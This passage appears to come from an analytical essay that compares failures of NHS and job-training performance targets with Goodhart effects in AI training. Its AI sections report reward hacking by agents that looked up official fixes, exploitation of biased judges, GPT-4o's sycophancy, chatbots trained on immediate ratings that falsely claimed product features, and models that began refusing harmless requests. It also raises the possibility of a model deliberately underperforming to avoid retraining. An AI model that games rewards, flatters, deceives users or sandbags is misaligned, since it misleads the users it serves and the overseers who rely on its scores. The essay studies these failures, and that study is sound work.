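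Discounting works less well when very large errors are possible. Suppose one version in 1,000 has a quirk that makes an automatic grader pass all its answers. The chance that at least one version has the quirk is 1% among ten versions but over 99% among 5,000, and a version with the quirk will win however dishonest it is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how likely very large discrepancies are. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal.

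**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when a high score takes the system into conditions where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. The controller's model of that relationship may have been too simple, though accurate enough in the ordinary range. Or the relationship itself may change at some boundary, as when a wind gauge starts to read too low in winds above its design limit. A hospital that cuts its average stay from nine days to seven may only be removing nights lost to late ward rounds, but cutting it to two will send home people who are still ill. In AI, a reward model learns from comparisons between fairly ordinary answers, and training can then produce answers unlike any that people compared. The closest of Smith's patterns is measure fixation, with some overlap with ossification because the measure no longer suits the conditions.

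**Causal Goodhart** comes from the controller's own intervention. Someone who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills may build so many that they slow the wind and invalidate the model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an AI example. Informative answers may tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality. Optimising for its scores then produces longer answers that are no better, which is another case of measure fixation. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where somebody sets the measure directly, such as a teacher who changes pupils' grades. These cases correspond to misrepresentation.

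**Adversarial Goodhart** involves another agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. Sometimes the agent only needs to know which measure the regulator will use. It promotes options that serve its own goals and whose scores greatly overstate how well they serve hers, and she tends to pick those options when she selects the highest scores. In other cases, the regulator rewards the agent for high scores, and the agent finds a way to produce them that she overlooked. Manheim and Garrabrant call these cases cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

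Most of the conduct Smith's interviewees described, including the double-counting of patients, belongs under this last heading. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded adversarial effects on the grounds that the models in its experiments were not capable enough to manipulate the measure actively. That assumption no longer looks safe, since some agents in *Maco-RL* searched a software project's history for the official fix.

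Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal effects, because neither requires anyone to intervene. Training can also produce causal effects, but it can produce adversarial effects only if one counts the model as an agent with goals of its own. Publication can produce all four.

Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms only partly match Smith's list. Suboptimization and myopia concern what the measure leaves out (other units and later years, respectively), and either can arise through any of the four mechanisms. Gaming has no real counterpart, because the mechanisms explain how a score can overstate the result, but not why anyone would hold the score down. Explaining that requires a sequence of targets, each depending on the last result, which Manheim and Garrabrant's simple models do not include. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) makes the broader criticism that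 these models do not fully formalise the problem.

### How a model differs from a manager

Managers and doctors bring professional aims to the job. Where outputs are hard to measure, Smith suggested relying less on the measurement scheme and more on the NHS's old "clan" control. He cited the management scholar Ouchi, who thought bureaucratic control might be harmful in such conditions. The medical director who refused to admit patients merely to improve the activity figures was applying a standard of good medicine that did not come from the figures.

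Manheim and Garrabrant represent the effect of an incentive as

$$G_{\text{after}} = G_{\text{before}} + M,$$

where $G_{\text{before}}$ is what the agent already wanted and $M$ is the regulator's measure. This describes a manager with a bonus fairly well. In training, however, the reward can also change the first term. A model does not start from nothing, since learning to predict text and any earlier training have given it tendencies that may work against a bad reward. But those tendencies depend on the same parameters that each further round of training alters, so a developer has less reason than a minister to count on them.

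Another difference is that training can produce cheating without any intention to cheat, as with the copied solution. This makes some tricks less likely. A manager can hear of a trick from a colleague and use it the next day, while training mostly strengthens behaviour the model has already shown. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments with biased automatic judges. In two settings the models did not learn to exploit the bias, possibly because the behaviour it favoured was too rare for them to come across in the time available. Where models did start to exploit the bias, the biased reward kept rising while an unbiased one stalled or fell.

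Publicity also matters less in AI training. Published figures work partly through shame and outside pressure, but developers seldom publish the metrics they train on, and those metrics affect a model even if it has no access to them. In public services, a controller can sometimes reduce manipulation by keeping a measure secret, a strategy Manheim discusses. Secrecy offers little protection in training, because each parameter update carries information about what scored well, and it denies outsiders the chance to notice a bad measure.

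The developer, however, has more control than a ministry. It can read every attempt, undo a training run and start again. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a second model to examine each piece of code that passed its tests, and giving no reward to code that the second model classified as successful cheating. A health department could not audit every treatment before deciding whether to count it. But the second model's verdict is also a measure, and the model being trained can learn to exploit its errors.

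### Is it all one phenomenon?

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that the same process, which they call proxy failure, occurs despite such differences. Their first example is from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid a bounty for rats, and later for rats' tails. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but tailless rats soon appeared in the streets and some people began breeding rats.

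They claim that pressure towards failure arises when rewards or selection depend on the proxy and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that do not serve the goal. This can happen without anyone intending it. In the brain, they treat dopamine as a proxy for value and competing neural representations as the agents, so an addictive drug raises the proxy without the usual benefit. Their example from evolution is the opossum, whose newborns race to the mother's teats. One observer counted 18 newborns competing for 13 teats. The race favours healthy young, but also weak ones that have put their growth into strong forearms.

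John and colleagues do not claim that the proxy always fails. A company whose sales staff make many short, useless calls loses money, so its managers have a reason to correct this before the company goes bankrupt. Customers who use a model every day could put similar pressure on an AI developer, but customers who choose a model by its published scores would apply much less.

They also regroup Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms into errors of inference (regressional and extremal effects) and effects that involve changes in the world (causal and adversarial). They regard causal and adversarial effects as functionally equivalent because they differ only in how the proxy is raised. On this view, it hardly matters whether a trained model counts as an adversary. That seems right for measure fixation but not for gaming, which depends on what the agent expects.

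The journal printed the article with several replies. In one, *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science*, Higgins, Gillett and colleagues (2024) accept the framework but argue that much of the damage happens earlier, when people reduce a complicated measure to something easy to read. Their example is a 36-item test of how well people read emotions from photographs of eyes. Researchers routinely add the answers into one score, although several studies have found that the items do not measure a single ability. An honesty score could have the same fault before any training on it begins.

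Watve (2024), in *Proxy failure in academia*, thinks the article understates how far the problem can go. He argues that different players in academia reinforce each other's proxy failures, and that some proxies eventually destroy the goal. If this applies to AI, it applies most directly to publication, where developers, customers and investors may all prefer a simple number.

George Ainslie replies that natural selection is too slow to guide a person's choices, so the brain's goals must themselves rest on reward. On this view, an addiction differs from an ordinary goal only in that the preference for it is temporary. Similarly, a trained model's aims come partly from the reward, so the reward can be said to have failed only by comparison with what the developer wanted. John and colleagues agree that any claim of failure is relative to the regulator's goal.

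In the objection that matters most for Smith's list, Jonathan Bartlett argues that the article confuses two kinds of selection. A person can choose an action now for a benefit expected later, whereas natural selection can only favour what already works. On that distinction, training updates resemble natural selection because they strengthen behaviour that has already scored well. But a model that can plan may also choose actions for their expected consequences, and it could have a reason to underperform if it expects a good score to lead to unwelcome training.

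## Why does unmeasured work get neglected?

Working hours are limited, so extra time on measured work often comes at the expense of unmeasured work, which is how tunnel vision arises. In an example from Goddard and Smith, the NHS sets a target for the share of prescriptions that use generic drugs (unbranded versions of a medicine), and managers and doctors may become so preoccupied with it that they neglect other, equally worthwhile changes in prescribing. Nobody in this example cheats, and the increase in generic prescribing may be entirely real.

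Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explained such neglect in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, using a model that Bevan and Hood call classic. One dispute at the time was whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to speak and write well. Earlier theory was not much help, because it mostly treated a job as a single task. In such models, the main drawback of a bonus is that it makes the worker's income depend partly on luck. When a job has several tasks, a bonus also affects how the worker divides her attention between them.

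### Two tasks and one bonus

Suppose a teacher puts effort $e_1$ into basic skills, which a test measures, and effort $e_2$ into independent thinking, which no test measures. Her effort costs her

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1^2 + e_2^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}e_1e_2.$$

The squared terms mean that each further hour on a task is harder than the last. The final term means that work on one task makes work on the other more tiring. The teacher cares about both tasks, and each unit of effort on either is worth 1 to her without any pay. The controller then adds a bonus $b$ for each unit of effort on basic skills. The teacher raises each kind of effort until the last unit costs her as much as it brings in:

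$$e_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_2 = 1 + b, \qquad e_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_1 = 1.$$

For bonuses up to 1, the solution is $e_1 = (2 + 4b)/3$ and $e_2 = (2 - 2b)/3$. Suppose the value of her teaching is the product $e_1e_2$, so neither skill is worth anything without the other.

| Bonus $b$ | Effort on basic skills | Effort on independent thinking | Total effort | Value $e_1e_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
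| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

Strengthening the bonus improves the teaching at first and then ruins it. At $b = 1$ the teacher works harder than under any weaker bonus, and a controller who has only the test results sees effort on basic skills triple.

Each extra unit of effort on basic skills takes half a unit away from independent thinking. This exchange raises the value while the two efforts are about equal. The turning point comes at $b = 0.25$, when the teacher puts twice as much effort into basic skills as into independent thinking. By $b = 0.5$, the value is back where it was without a bonus.

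Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a general rule for the best bonus when nobody can measure the second task. For an agent who does not mind risk, it is

$$b = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}},$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on each task. The fraction is the rate of displacement, one half in the example. The controller should therefore pay for what the extra measured work is worth, minus what the lost unmeasured work was worth. Their rule also takes the agent's own costs and satisfactions into account, which lowers the best bonus in the example from 0.25 to about 0.14. If the agent dislikes risk and the measurement is noisy, the best bonus is smaller still.

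The result depends on two features of the job. First, the tasks compete for effort. If teaching basic skills made independent thinking easier to teach, the displacement term would change sign, and a bonus for basic skills would increase effort on both. Second, extra measured work can't easily make up for missing unmeasured work. If the value of the teaching were the sum of the two efforts, it would keep rising with the bonus, and the neglect would do no harm.

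Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an extreme case, in which a homeowner hires a contractor to remodel a house. She can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and if he provides none of these, the job is worthless to her. Because he can shift his attention freely between punctuality and the unmeasured work, any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads him to neglect the rest entirely. The best contract therefore pays a fixed sum with no bonus. This result depends on the assumption that the contractor enjoys working up to a certain point and, within that limit, is willing to divide his time as the client prefers. A contractor who would do nothing without a bonus would need a different contract.

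Holmstrom and Milgrom draw some of their evidence from how companies pay people. Fast-food franchisees, who run their own restaurants, kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay. According to the model, a manager with a strong sales bonus would neglect the long-term value of a restaurant that somebody else owns. The difference in pay suggests that companies set pay as if neglect were a real danger, but it does not show that neglect occurs.

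### The Bristol Eye Hospital

In the early 2000s, Bristol's eye hospital had a target for seeing new outpatients but none for seeing follow-up patients. According to Public Finance's *NAO will need more funds to audit targets* (2003), managers cancelled follow-up appointments to meet the target, and 25 people went blind or lost some of their sight. *On target?*, a July 2003 report by MPs on the Public Administration Select Committee, brought the case to national attention. Bevan and Hood add that the 25 cases occurred over two years, that they came to light through clinical incident forms, and that the true number is probably higher.

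Clinic time can be moved almost as freely as attention in the contractor example, since a doctor can give the same half-hour to a new patient or a returning one. Many eye patients have chronic conditions such as glaucoma, for which a quick diagnosis achieves little without follow-up. Seeing more new patients also adds to the unmeasured follow-up work, because some will need to come back for years.

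The hospital still did some follow-up, whereas the contractor in the model would have done none. Its staff probably kept doing it because they still cared about their existing patients, which corresponds to the teacher's own motive in the two-task example.

It is harder to say how much of the damage the target caused. Long after the Bristol scandal, a Royal College of Ophthalmologists (2017) survey of all consultant ophthalmologists in the UK found that up to 22 patients a month might be losing vision because of delays in treatment and follow-up. The College connected the delays with growing demand, as earlier diagnosis and successful new treatments brought in more patients. For Bristol, it blamed both insufficient capacity and the targets for new patients, which seems the fairest reading. With enough clinics, the hospital could have met its target and kept its follow-up appointments too.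 The shortage meant that somebody had to wait, and the target influenced who. England's present 18-week standard has a similar gap, because its clock stops when treatment begins.

The public discussion was less careful. Tony Wright, who chaired the committee, complained in a debate recorded in Hansard (2004) that the number of victims had grown from tens to hundreds as the story spread, and to thousands by the time *The Sun* reported it. He also said that almost none of the committee's witnesses wanted to abolish targets. People who ran health, police and education services repeatedly told the MPs that targets gave them a focus. The chief constable of Thames Valley, for example, said that a campaign against street robbery had energised his whole force.

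Focus and tunnel vision look much the same because both draw people's attention to the target and away from other things. Whether this does harm depends on what people would otherwise have been doing. If police officers chase robbers instead of attending a weekly meeting, the public probably gains. In Bristol, the target displaced work that protected people's sight.

People inside the service could see the problem. An eye surgeon described it to the committee, and junior and middle-ranking public service staff gave the MPs some of the most powerful evidence they heard, during a visit to Bristol in December 2002. One MP recalled the staff saying that senior people in the health service were too afraid to challenge the system. A surgeon's worry about cancelled appointments does not appear in a table of waiting times, so the controller learns of it only if somebody is willing to pass it on.

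### Does care outside the targets get worse?

An example from one hospital can show that neglect happens, but not how large it usually is. Bevan and Hood cite a study that compared hospitals' star ratings with the quality of their critical care for adults and found no relationship. A clinical service could therefore be very poor in a hospital with three stars or excellent in one with none. The ratings were evidently a bad guide to care they did not measure, but a comparison like this cannot show whether they made that care worse.

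A payment scheme for British family doctors allows a better test. The Quality and Outcomes Framework pays practices for meeting quality indicators, so only some kinds of care earn money. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, a systematic review, brings together studies that compared care after the payments began with what earlier trends predicted. Suppose 60%, 62% and 64% of patients received a certain check in the three years before the scheme. The trend predicts 70% three years later. An actual figure of 69% then counts as a one-point decline, even though more patients are getting the check than before.

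The review found no strong evidence of any effect on care that earned no payment after one year, but some evidence of small declines relative to the trend by three years. The multitask model predicts a decline, but the effect is much smaller than the Bristol case might suggest.

The gains from the payments were also modest, which may be part of the explanation, since a scheme that draws little extra effort into paid work need not take much away from unpaid work. After one year, recorded processes of care, such as whether a doctor did and noted a given check, were better than the trend. By three years, the simpler processes were no longer consistently ahead, and the gains on the more complex ones had shrunk. The pressure also differed, because managers of badly rated hospitals risked losing their jobs, whereas family doctors stood to earn extra money.

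This timing matters when evaluating new schemes, because an evaluation after one year would have overstated the benefits, which were clearest then, and missed the neglect, which was not yet visible.

The review also found that recorded quality fell when the payments stopped, often by at least as much as it had risen when they began. In the two-task example, removing the bonus takes the teacher back to where she started. A fall below the starting point could mean that the payments weakened the doctors' own motive to do the work, or that the doctors kept doing the work but stopped recording it. Only the first would mean worse care for patients, but which one happened cannot be determined from the recorded figures.

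### Rewards that leave something out

Neglect in AI needs a different explanation, because an AI in training does not get tired or run out of afternoon appointments. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell offered a general one in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, the state of the world has $L$ attributes, and the principal wants more of each. The agent's reward depends on only $J$ of them, where $J < L$. A resource constraint connects all the attributes, so beyond some point the agent can increase one only by reducing another. The agent keeps increasing its reward as long as it can.

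Under these assumptions, the agent pushes the omitted attributes as low as they will go, because anything it takes from them can be used to raise the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when the principal's utility eventually falls below any given level. Roughly, this happens when no gain in the rewarded attributes can make up for ever larger losses in the others.

As an invented example, suppose an assistant's answers have two qualities, detail $a$ and candour $c$, which must add up to 10. Their value to the user is $\ln a + \ln c$, but the reward counts only detail. Training starts at $a = 2$ and $c = 8$, where the value is 2.77. The reward and the value rise together until both qualities are at 5, where the value peaks at 3.22. As detail increases further, the value falls to 2.20 at $a = 9$ and −2.30 at $a = 9.99$. As candour approaches zero, the value falls without limit, while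 the reward improves by less and less. The early gain and later collapse resemble the effects of the weak and strong bonuses.

This result depends on each assumption. If candour could not fall below 1, the loss would stop at 2.20, which is worse than the starting point but not disastrous. If the value were $a + c$, it would stay at 10 throughout. Real training also ends after a limited number of rounds, and developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

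The resource constraint is the most doubtful assumption for a language model. A more detailed answer need not be less candid. The outcome depends on whether the parameter changes that increase the rewarded behaviour also improve or worsen the unrewarded behaviour. Training a model to follow instructions could easily make it more honest as a side effect. Training can also make unrewarded behaviour worse, as when the image-and-text models in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* began to refuse harmless requests. The theorem covers only cases where the two behaviours conflict, and that conflict has to be established separately.

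### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One such conflict is between pleasing users and telling them they are wrong. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation.

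OpenAI trained the model on a weighted combination of reward signals for such things as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users liked it. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. One was an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

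Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably favoured agreement. OpenAI also saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it generally did.

The company does not publish the weights, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user feedback gives the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If user feedback makes up 30% of the reward, the frank answer scores higher, by 7.1 to 6.9. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8. The scores from each signal are the same in both cases, so a developer who checked only the primary signal would still see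 the frank answer ahead.

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it. Automatic tests covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The company also had tests for hallucination (making up facts) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release. Experienced staff talked with the model and judged how it felt to use. A small number of users also tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how two groups respond to two versions of a product. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

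None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Company researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not part of the release process. The automatic tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version.

That last result was weaker evidence than it appeared. The new reward signal came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test counted the same kind of rating, so the test showed that the model had earned approval but not how its candour had changed. This is the same circularity as in the Patient's Charter, although OpenAI says only that the test lacked the right signals.

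Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", though they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose the good numbers over these impressions, which it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, it could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

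In its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results are good.

In its account, OpenAI is candid about the tests but calls its explanation of the causes an early assessment, saying that the changes "may have" tipped the balance together. It does not report training the same model without the thumbs-up signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed. The gap in the testing is much better established, because OpenAI knew what its own release process included.

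### Does the comparison hold?

The GPT-4o case fits the theorem imperfectly. Candour was still part of the training reward, since the primary signal apparently discouraged sycophancy, but that signal had less influence than before. The case also involves some measure fixation, because a thumbs-up was meant to indicate a helpful answer and users sometimes gave it for an agreeable one. Tunnel vision is clearest in the decision to release the model, which was made with numbers for what users liked but none for sycophancy.

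The people who made that decision were in much the same position as the managers in Bristol. In both places a measured result looked good, but experienced staff had doubts that no indicator could measure. The comparison with AI developers is therefore very close, and it doesn't depend on a theory of how models learn. The main difference is that OpenAI could restore the old version within days, while the Bristol patients' loss of sight was permanent.

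An overstretched hospital may neglect almost any work that nobody counts, because all its work uses the same staff and hours. Training a model involves no such general shortage. It damages an unmeasured behaviour when that behaviour gets in the way of a higher reward, as frankness does when users reward agreement, but it may leave other unmeasured behaviour alone or even improve it. A developer therefore cannot assume that everything outside the reward is getting worse. Where a conflict exists, however, the damage could go further than in a hospital, because training can also weaken the tendencies that would have limited it.

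## Why do other units and later years lose out?

A family doctor who prescribes Zyban, a drug that helps people stop smoking, pays for it out of this year's budget. If it works, the patient may avoid a serious illness many years later. Goddard and Smith use this example to illustrate myopia, but it also involves suboptimization, because much of any money saved will go to other parts of the health service. In Bristol, the hospital that met the target was also treating the patients who lost their sight, but when the harm falls on another organisation or a later year, the people who cause it may never find out.

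### Work that several units share

Smith points out that teams produce most of what public services achieve. A stroke patient's recovery, for instance, depends on the ambulance crew, the hospital ward, the family doctor and whoever arranges care at home. A controller can reward each for their own part or all of them for the joint result, and both choices cause problems.

Rewarding units separately encourages each one to pass costs to the others. Goddard and Smith cite targets for shorter hospital stays, which do not measure the extra work for family doctors and social services. Suppose that sending a patient home one night early saves the hospital £400 but costs the local council £500 in home care. The public loses £100. If the home care cost only £250, the public would gain £150. The hospital's average stay falls by the same amount in both cases, so a controller cannot tell from that figure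 alone whether the hospital has become more efficient or shifted its costs.

The benefit offices that resisted new information technology were in a similar position, because the retraining counted against each office's own target while the whole agency gained from the technology. A manager could support the project and still have good reason to want other offices to go first. Smith also mentions schools, whose work affects truancy and, through it, many wider social problems. A school judged by its examination results bears few of the consequences of those problems.

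Rewarding the joint result creates a different problem, free-riding, in which members of a team rely on each other's efforts. Suppose ten people share a team bonus equally, and an extra hour of work by any of them adds £50 to it. Whoever works the hour receives only £5, so someone who values her free time at £20 an hour will go home. Yet if all ten worked the extra hour, each would receive £50 for time worth £20. Joint targets therefore become weaker incentives as the team grows, because each member gets a smaller share of what her own effort adds.

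Smith doubted that suboptimization could always be solved. He thought the controller had to accept a trade-off between the useful incentives a scheme creates and the harm it does to cooperation.

Goddard and colleagues found the same conflict within hospital trusts, whose mostly financial objectives often clashed with their doctors' clinical priorities. All eight trusts were trying to involve doctors in management, which was hardest where the trust was short of money and expected them to help cut services. One chief executive said his organisation had failed partly because its clinical staff had taken so little part in running it. The trusts mainly used individual appraisals and separate departmental budgets to pass their objectives down to staff. A separate budget gives a department a reason to save money, but the department can also do this by shifting costs to other departments.

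This evidence consists of examples and managers' accounts, which show that the conflict exists but not how much cost it shifts between units. Measuring that would require figures from both units, such as the hospital's savings and the council's bills for the same patients.

### Could parts of an AI system work against each other?

A single model trained on a single reward has no other unit to burden, but suboptimization becomes possible when a developer builds a system from several agents and rewards them separately. Suppose one agent is rewarded for writing code quickly and another for each fault it finds in that code. Training could favour a writer that leaves obvious faults and a reviewer that reports them. Both agents would score well, but the user would wait longer for the same program.

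The developer could instead reward both agents for the finished program. A model does not value free time as people do, so it would gain by free-riding only if the reward penalised long answers or heavy use of computing power. However, an agent that contributed nothing to a successful attempt would receive the same reward as the agent that solved the problem. Over many attempts, useful contributions will still coincide with success more often than useless ones, but with more agents it takes more attempts to tell the two apart.

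These are predictions based on how such systems learn, and there is little direct evidence for them. The sycophantic GPT-4o update is a better-documented case, in which changes that had each looked beneficial apparently did harm together. OpenAI does not say that different teams owned the different measures, so the case shows that assessing changes separately can miss a problem, but not that teams pursued their own scores at each other's expense.

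Where a company makes one team responsible for speed and another for safety, Smith's pattern should carry over almost unchanged, because the team members are employees with targets. For models, the pattern is a reasonable hypothesis wherever the developer has split the reward. Unlike a health ministry, which may have no authority over social services, the developer owns every part of the system, so it can choose to score the final result.

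### Results that arrive after the manager has left

Outcome measures lag behind the work, so this year's figure may reflect many years of earlier work, and the effects of current work may not show up for years. In Smith's example, an industrialist's report had proposed giving more weight to police measures such as the share of reported crimes that lead to a prosecution, but Smith argued that many outcomes of police work take years to develop. A chief constable who starts a good programme for teenagers will therefore have to fund it now, while a successor may get the credit.

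Managers who expect to move on have less reason to care about such delayed effects. Suppose a hospital's chief executive has a one-in-four chance of leaving each year. The chance that she will still be there after ten years is $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%. If she cares only about results that appear while she is in charge, a benefit worth £1 million in ten years is worth about £56,000 to her now, so she will reject a programme that would achieve it for £100,000. The same reasoning applies to harm, since she will probably have left before a problem that takes ten years to appear. Most managers also care about their patients, so this calculation exaggerates the effect.

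Sometimes the controller is short-sighted. One chief executive whom Goddard and colleagues interviewed complained that the NHS had treated his trust "like lepers" for failing to balance its books in a single year. He thought a private company going through similar changes would have judged itself against a five-year plan. The government of the time had set a ten-year target for reducing deaths from major diseases, but Goddard and Smith thought even this was relatively short and would favour changes in hospital treatment over prevention.

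### Do early results predict later ones?

Early measures would do little harm if they predicted later benefits. Economists could check this using American job-training programmes. The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) funded training for disadvantaged people through more than 600 local centres. Officials judged the centres by trainees' employment and hourly wages when they left the programme, and by their employment and weekly earnings 13 weeks later. A centre that met its standards received extra money for its next group of trainees, but could not pay it out as staff bonuses.

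Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, explain why the system used such early measures. (This Smith is Jeffrey Smith, not the York economist.) Managers need feedback while they can still act on it, and estimating a programme's true effect takes years, costs a lot and invites disputes about method. For one trainee, that effect can be written as

$$\sum_{a=0}^{A} \frac{Y^1_a - Y^0_a}{(1+r)^a} - c,$$

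where $Y^1_a$ is what the trainee earns in period $a$ after the training, $Y^0_a$ is what she would have earned without it, $r$ is the interest rate and $c$ is the cost. The performance standard, in simplified form, asked only whether the average $Y^1$ in the first period reached a threshold. It left out all the later periods. It also left out $Y^0$, so a centre got full credit for people who would have found work anyway.

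Good training can even lower early earnings, because it may lead people to seek more education. Suppose two trainees would each have earned $10,000 a year without the programme. One takes a job at $12,000 a year and stays at that wage. The other earns $4,000 a year for two years while studying, then $16,000 a year. Ignoring interest and training costs, the first has gained $10,000 after five years and the second $6,000. After ten years, the gains are $20,000 and $36,000. A measure of earnings at 13 weeks would rank the first trainee higher, even though the second gains more over ten years.

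The test used data from an experiment at 16 of the centres. Researchers gave a random selection of accepted applicants access to the programme and excluded the others for 18 months. They surveyed both groups after about 18 months (83% responded) and a random part of the sample again after about 30 months (77% responded).

An experiment like this gives the average effect for a group but not for each person, since nobody can observe the same applicant both with and without training. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, dealt with this in two ways. They first assumed that people would keep the same rank in the earnings distribution with or without training, so they could compare the median person in one group with the median person in the other, and do the same at every other rank. Among women, the programme had no effect on the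 lowest fifth, who earned nothing over the 18 months in either case. It raised earnings by a fairly steady $800 or so from there to the 90th percentile, and by more in the top tenth. The pattern for men was similar but less precise.

Their second method needed no such assumption. They divided the applicants into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as age, education and time since their last job. They then checked whether the subgroups with the best early results had also gained most from the programme. They adjusted the gains for non-participation, because 41% of the men and 37% of the women offered training never took part.

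With both methods, the early measures did not predict the later effects, and in some cases the relationship was negative. The 2002 paper had described the relationship as weak and sometimes perverse. Heckman and colleagues also looked for harm from "cream skimming", the practice of choosing applicants who will help a centre meet its standards. They found little loss of efficiency, and perhaps a small gain. This is plausible given the women's results, because choosing between applicants who would each gain about $800 makes little difference to the total gain.

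*Do Job Corps performance measures track program impacts?* (Schochet and Burghardt, 2008) used nine years of follow-up data rather than thirty months. Job Corps, the largest federal training programme for disadvantaged young people, had also gone through a randomised evaluation. The programme's effects on key outcomes were not associated with the centres' measured performance.

These studies show that the measures were poor guides to lasting benefit, but they don't quite show myopia. A centre that admitted people who would have found jobs anyway would get good scores and have little effect, even if officials measured earnings for 20 years. The performance standards covered too short a period and didn't compare trainees' outcomes with what would have happened without the programme, and either fault could produce a weak correlation. The 2002 paper found that centres responded to the standards,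 so they probably misdirected some effort, but how much long-term benefit trainees lost as a result is unknown. The 16 JTPA centres had volunteered for the experiment, and Heckman and colleagues call their results suggestive for the programme as a whole.

### Training on first impressions

AI developers face a similar delay when they train a model on people's judgements of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person can usually rate advice as soon as she has read it, but its value to her depends on what happens when she follows it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that the advice influences what she expects to happen. Training can therefore raise ratings by leading the model to make users too optimistic.

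They tested this with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, a customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot could look up the products' features, while the customer had to ask. The outcome counted as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product did not meet the requirement. If the product met it, the outcome was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,500 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one was $1,000 would score 0.67.

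A larger language model played the customer and supplied the ratings for training. One group of chatbots learned from ratings given right after the conversation. For the other group, the larger model simulated the purchase and its result before giving a rating. Liang and colleagues call this second method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

In one comparison, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged a rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average outcome was −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The version trained with hindsight got a lower rating, 0.41, but a positive outcome of 0.18. The outcome was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own smaller model simulated the results, so the gain did not depend on a very capable simulator.

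Liang and colleagues then ran a similar shopping exercise with 200 people, half using each kind of chatbot. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
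| Average outcome | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots.

The delay in this experiment was very short, however. Participants learned within the same session whether a product met a clearly stated requirement, and most good or bad advice takes longer to reveal itself. Liang and colleagues offer a mathematical result on how much longer a judge would have to wait. If the judge sees the first $N$ steps of what follows, the error in comparing two ways of behaving is at most

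$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

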